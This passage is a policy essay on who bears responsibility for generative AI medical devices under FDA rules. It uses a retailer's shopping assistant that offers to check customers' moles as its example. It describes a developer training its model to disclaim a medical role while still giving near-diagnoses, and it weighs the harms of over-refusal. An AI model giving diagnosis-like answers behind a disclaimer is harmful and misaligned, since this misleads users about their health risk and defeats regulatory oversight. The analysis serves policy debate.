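Commenters on the FDA's paper in October 2026 disagreed about who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies making the tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

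Others would divide the work among more parties. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an American Medical Association brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The FDA suggests in its own paper that health care institutions, payers and standards bodies might help monitor generative devices, according to *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by the insurer Medmarc. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants risk assessments to account for whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it.

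The providers have a good point about hospitals, since a doctor can't test a model on thousands of cases before using it on one patient. But most of this debate assumes that a doctor or hospital is involved. The retailer's case involves only two companies and a customer with a mole. If "developers should be responsible", it is then unclear whether the developer is the company that trained the model or the one that turned it into a shopping assistant.

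It would make sense to divide responsibility according to what each company could have known and changed. The retailer can read its own logs, switch off photo uploads and write to its customers. The developer can retrain the model, and it may hear about the same problem from many deployers. If three other shops have already reported that the model offers to check moles and the developer warns nobody, it deserves a large share of the blame. Device law is poorly suited to dividing responsibility this way because its first step is to identify the manufacturer. The retailer would do better with a contract that requires the developer to pass on such reports and share the cost of failures.

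### Training the model to deny a medical role

The intended use rules could also encourage companies to behave badly. If regulators treat a model's self-descriptions as important evidence, the easiest response is to change the self-descriptions. The developer could train its model to say, for example, "I'm not a doctor and I can't diagnose you, but that mole has an uneven border and two colours, which is typical of melanoma." The model no longer claims to be a doctor or to diagnose, but the customer still receives something very close to a diagnosis.

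The denial has some value because the assistant isn't a doctor, and saying so will make some customers more careful. But the company has reduced its legal risk much more than it has reduced the danger. The Chamber describes a similar problem in the FDA's risk framework, warning that sharp category lines create "perverse incentives" for manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the risk.

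A regulator could respond by judging the substance of the output, as the FDA already proposes to do when it assesses how strongly an output directs a patient to act. For example, it could delete every self-description and disclaimer from a sample of replies before reviewers decide whether the replies perform a medical task. Adding a denial would then not help the company in the review. Hall Render similarly advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions, as well as their stated claims, when they assess whether a function is a device.

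A drawback of a substance test is that it would cover a lot of useful information. A general assistant that explains what makes a mole suspicious helps people decide whether to see a doctor, including some who have no doctor to ask. If each such answer increased the risk of device regulation, companies would make their assistants refuse more questions. Refusals can also do harm, since someone who might have learned that a changing mole needs attention may wait another six months before seeing a doctor.

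How much users lose when an assistant refuses to assess their health depends heavily on the product. A shopping assistant's customers lose very little if it declines to assess a mole, because they can ask elsewhere. The same refusal by a widely used general assistant would affect far more people. Regulators could therefore reasonably expect a retailer to block personal assessments altogether, while giving a general assistant more freedom to explain symptoms and recommend care.

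### Reasons not to look at the logs

Using a company's knowledge as evidence can also favor companies that don't look for problems. The retailer's engineer found 180 offers because she searched for them. A competitor that deletes its logs after a day and routes complaints to an unread inbox will have less evidence against it, although its customers may be in more danger. Device law requires a system for handling complaints only if the product is a device, so that duty won't prompt a retailer that believes it sells a shopping assistant to look for such offers.

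Companies may also hesitate to add safeguards, because a filter for questions about melanoma, for example, shows that the company foresaw those questions. The Chamber asked the FDA to clarify that safeguards should not by themselves decide whether a function is a device. The FDA could grant that request with little downside, since a company with a medical purpose would normally leave other evidence of it.

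There are several ways to make ignorance less attractive, and each has drawbacks:

- **Counting what a company should have known.** A regulator could treat the retailer as aware of anything that a reasonable review would have found. This removes the advantage of an unread inbox, but small deployers would have to pay for monitoring, and it moves the law further from what the company actually intended.
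- **Protecting companies that look and act.** The FDA could promise not to use the results of a log review as evidence of intent if the company fixes the problem by a deadline and warns affected customers. Without a firm deadline, a company could keep a popular feature for months while claiming to be working on it.
- **Requiring outside review.** Independent clinicians could examine samples of conversations, as the FDA is considering for devices after they reach the market. This would cost money and expose private health questions to more people. Lenz's doubts about the FDA's legal power to monitor devices would apply even more strongly to shopping assistants.

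The best place to start seems to be protecting companies that look for problems and act on what they find. This protection resembles the FDA's 2021 limit on using a company's knowledge against it, but would also require the company to respond. The retailer could then search its logs for mentions of moles without fearing that the search would become the main evidence against it. It would lose the protection if it found the 180 offers and left them in place because they were good for sales.
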